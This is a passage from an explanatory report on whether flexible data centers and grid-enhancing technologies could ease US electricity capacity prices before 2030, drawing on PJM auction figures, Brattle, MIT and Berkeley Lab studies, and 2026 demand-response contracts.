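Growth among other customers is a bigger problem for anyone using the result to plan for 2030. Utilities expect those customers to add about 76 GW to the summer peak by then. New homes and factories mostly won't switch off on request, so that growth needs new supply however flexible data centers are. Norris and colleagues say their analysis doesn't mean the country can avoid building power plants and lines.

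### Would more flexibility lower prices?

Fitting more demand onto the grid doesn't necessarily make electricity cheaper. A flexible data center cuts its use in a few hours but adds to demand in all the others, so expensive plants may run more often. It also helps pay for existing plants and lines, and it can reduce the need for new ones. The net effect on prices depends on how much new capacity it avoids.

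In the earlier example, a region buys 100 GW of capacity at $50 per megawatt per day, until 5 GW of data center demand brings in plants that charge $150 and raises the price for everyone. If the data centers agree to switch off at the peak, and the grid operator leaves them out of its forecast, the price stays at $50. If they agree to cut only a quarter of their use, the region still has to buy 3.75 GW from the expensive plants, and the price rises to $150.

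Prices change more gradually in real markets, but PJM is in a similar position. Its last auction ended at the price cap and fell 6.8 GW short of the reliability target. Virginia's data centers, which 451 Research expects to need 16.6 GW in 2026, could cover about 4 GW of that gap by cutting their demand by a quarter. This would reduce the risk of blackouts, but the price would probably stay at or near the cap until the rest of the gap closed.

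Models of the whole system do show savings. *The Untapped Grid* (Hledik, Lam and Peters, 2026), a Brattle study for two groups that promote better use of the grid, models a hypothetical utility whose peak demand grows by a third. If the utility builds new infrastructure as usual, average rates rise by 1.4 percent. If customers reduce their peak use enough to raise the system's utilization by 10 percent, rates fall by 3.4 percent.

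Much of that saving comes from customers other than data centers. Half of the new demand is from smaller customers, such as those with electric cars and heat pumps, and existing customers help by using batteries and smart thermostats. The comparison also assumes that new customers don't pay their full costs under existing rates. A tariff that charged them those costs in full would prevent the 1.4 percent increase without any flexibility.

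Scaling the results to the whole country suggests savings of $110 to $170 billion over ten years, or roughly 0.2 to 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. By comparison, data centers add about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour to wholesale prices in PJM through capacity costs alone. Hledik and colleagues call their analysis a proof of concept and say that each utility needs its own study.

MIT researchers found something similar in a model that calculates the cheapest mix of power plants. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that average energy costs might fall if data centers moved a significant part of their use to off-peak hours. It also reports that emissions rose by up to 3 percent in two regions with more coal and gas, because the cheapest plants to run for longer were sometimes fossil-fueled.

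### Why don't utilities and data centers do more of this?

Millican and colleagues blame institutions more than technology. Under traditional regulation, a utility earns a return of about 9 to 10 percent on shareholders' investment, so it profits more from building than from using existing lines well. If shareholders funded half of a $100 million line, they would earn $4.5 to $5 million in the first year. If $5 million of sensors did the same job and shareholders again funded half, they would earn about $0.25 million.

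This is a good explanation for the slow spread of dynamic line rating. It explains less about advanced conductors, because utilities do earn a return on that capital investment, though a smaller one than on a new line. Chojkiewicz and colleagues add that major US planning studies either consider only new lines or leave out the most widely used advanced conductor, so planners can't choose the omitted options when they use those models.

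FERC Order 1920, a 2024 federal rule, requires planners to consider grid-enhancing technologies (GETs). Millican and colleagues also discuss performance-based regulation, which ties a utility's profit to results such as lower costs or faster connections. They caution that it has had mixed results in Britain and that US experience with it is limited.

The obstacle to demand response for data center owners is the value of the computing they would give up. Zeoli's figures put the rent for an A100 chip at no less than $1.02 an hour, and a server with eight of them is rated at 6.5 kilowatts. Switching off the server gives up about $1,250 in rent for each megawatt-hour saved, more than ten times the wholesale price in PJM. The loss is smaller if the work can run later on chips that would otherwise be idle.

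High capacity prices could still make the trade worthwhile. At PJM's latest price, a megawatt of capacity costs about $119,000 a year, while giving up 0.5 percent of a year's computing on that megawatt would lose about $55,000 in rent. But a megawatt of advanced AI data center costs $40 million or more to build. The net gain of $64,000 is tiny by comparison and unlikely to change how a company designs or runs its data centers. FERC commissioner Judy Chang made a similar point about demand response in March 2026, saying that "price signals clearly are not enough" (Plautz 2026, *New rules could make data centers grid assets*).

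A company has a much stronger incentive to agree to cuts if doing so lets it open a year sooner. At the same rent, a megawatt earns about $11 million in that extra year, or 200 times what it loses from a 0.5 percent cut.

### Contracts in 2026

Google has agreed with utilities in the South and Midwest to cut its data centers' power use by a total of 1 GW when the grid is under strain. That is far more than the roughly 100 kilowatts involved in trials, but only a little over 1 percent of the average US data center demand that Berkeley Lab projects for 2030. Plautz reports that few other agreements are ready to use.

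Cryptocurrency miners have gone further. Norris and colleagues report that more than 750 megawatts of mining load in Texas is enrolled in a program that lets the grid operator control its demand. One company cut its use by as much as 95 percent at peak times, and in one month it earned more from demand response than from mining. Miners can stop at any moment without interrupting a customer's service, so their record is a poor guide to what AI companies will accept.

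Latitude Media's *A reality check on flexible data centers* asks whether AI companies will sign long-term agreements to stay flexible indefinitely. The doubt is reasonable, because a company gets the benefit of an early connection at the start but faces interruptions for years. Unless the contract has penalties or the utility can enforce cuts itself, a company may become less willing to accept interruptions once its data center is running.

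Utilities also need to know how quickly a data center can cut its power use and for how long. A promise to cut 50 megawatts within a minute helps after a power plant fails, while a heat wave may call for a cut that lasts ten hours. Trabish (2026) reports in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that utilities and data center companies still lack common operating guidelines. In March 2026, EPRI released Flex MOSAIC, a framework that describes a large customer's flexibility in standard terms, and the London trial used it to design its tests.

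### Berkeley Lab's "Speed to Power" report

In June 2026, Berkeley Lab published *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a report on connecting large customers that is separate from its electricity projection and its price study. *Speed to Power* describes 41 possible solutions in 13 areas, from better demand forecasts to new tariffs. The Department of Energy's Office of Electricity funded the work. Kahrl and Frick stress that the list is a reference for regulators, not a set of recommendations, so the report isn't an endorsement of the Columbia researchers' proposals.

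Most large customers now get firm service, meaning the utility builds enough capacity to supply them in every hour. *Leveraging Large Load Flexibility to Facilitate Access to Power While Protecting Customers* (Walsh, Farmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too slow and expensive for the current growth. Several of Kahrl and Frick's solutions would let a data center accept less than firm service.

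| Solution | How it works |
|---|---|
| Provisional interconnection | The data center connects early and accepts cuts until the utility finishes the necessary upgrades |
| Energy resource interconnection for loads | The data center accepts cuts whenever transmission is short, possibly for good, and pays less to connect |
| Flexible interconnection | A similar arrangement on lower-voltage local networks, with fixed or changing limits |
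| Interruptible service requirements | A large-load tariff makes accepting cuts a condition of service |
| Non-firm transmission service | The grid operator can cut the customer's supply when lines are full, after it has connected |

Whether the arrangement is permanent matters most for prices. A provisional connection gets a data center running sooner, but the utility still builds the full upgrade, and someone still pays for it. A permanent agreement can avoid part of that cost. Kahrl and Frick note that a grid operator might leave a customer with non-firm service out of the forecasts it uses to plan power plants and lines. Leaving that customer out could hold down capacity prices.

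On-site generators complicate the calculation. Kahrl and Frick give the example of a 300-megawatt data center with 250 megawatts of its own generation, which might readily accept cuts of up to 50 megawatts. But if its generators failed on a hot afternoon, it could draw the full 300 megawatts from the grid, and other customers would bear the risk. The grid operator would need either a way to disconnect it or reserves for that case.

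Kahrl and Frick think simpler changes, such as large-load tariffs and streamlined connection procedures, could take effect within one or two years. Non-firm transmission service would take longer. Berkeley Lab's *Beyond the Bottleneck* (2026), which announced the report, lists it among the options that need "significant methodological and procedural innovation". In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to create such a service, but only for data centers alongside power plants.

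### How much relief is possible before 2030?

Sensors and power flow devices could reduce congestion costs within a few years, and the busiest lines could later get new wires. The likely savings are worthwhile but small compared with recent price increases, and they will vary a lot from place to place.

Flexible data centers could do more, but probably not soon enough to lower PJM's capacity prices much this decade. PJM's December 2026 auction will largely set capacity prices until May 2030, and few data centers have binding agreements that would let PJM leave them out of its forecast.

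In Berkeley Lab's Reference Case, US data centers' demand could peak at about 90 GW in 2030. If every data center could cut its use by a quarter when demand on the grid is highest, that peak would be about 22 GW lower. Utilities expect peak demand to grow by 166 GW from 2025 to 2030. Even if their estimate of that growth is 50% too high, new power plants, batteries and other customers' savings would still have to cover about 90 GW.
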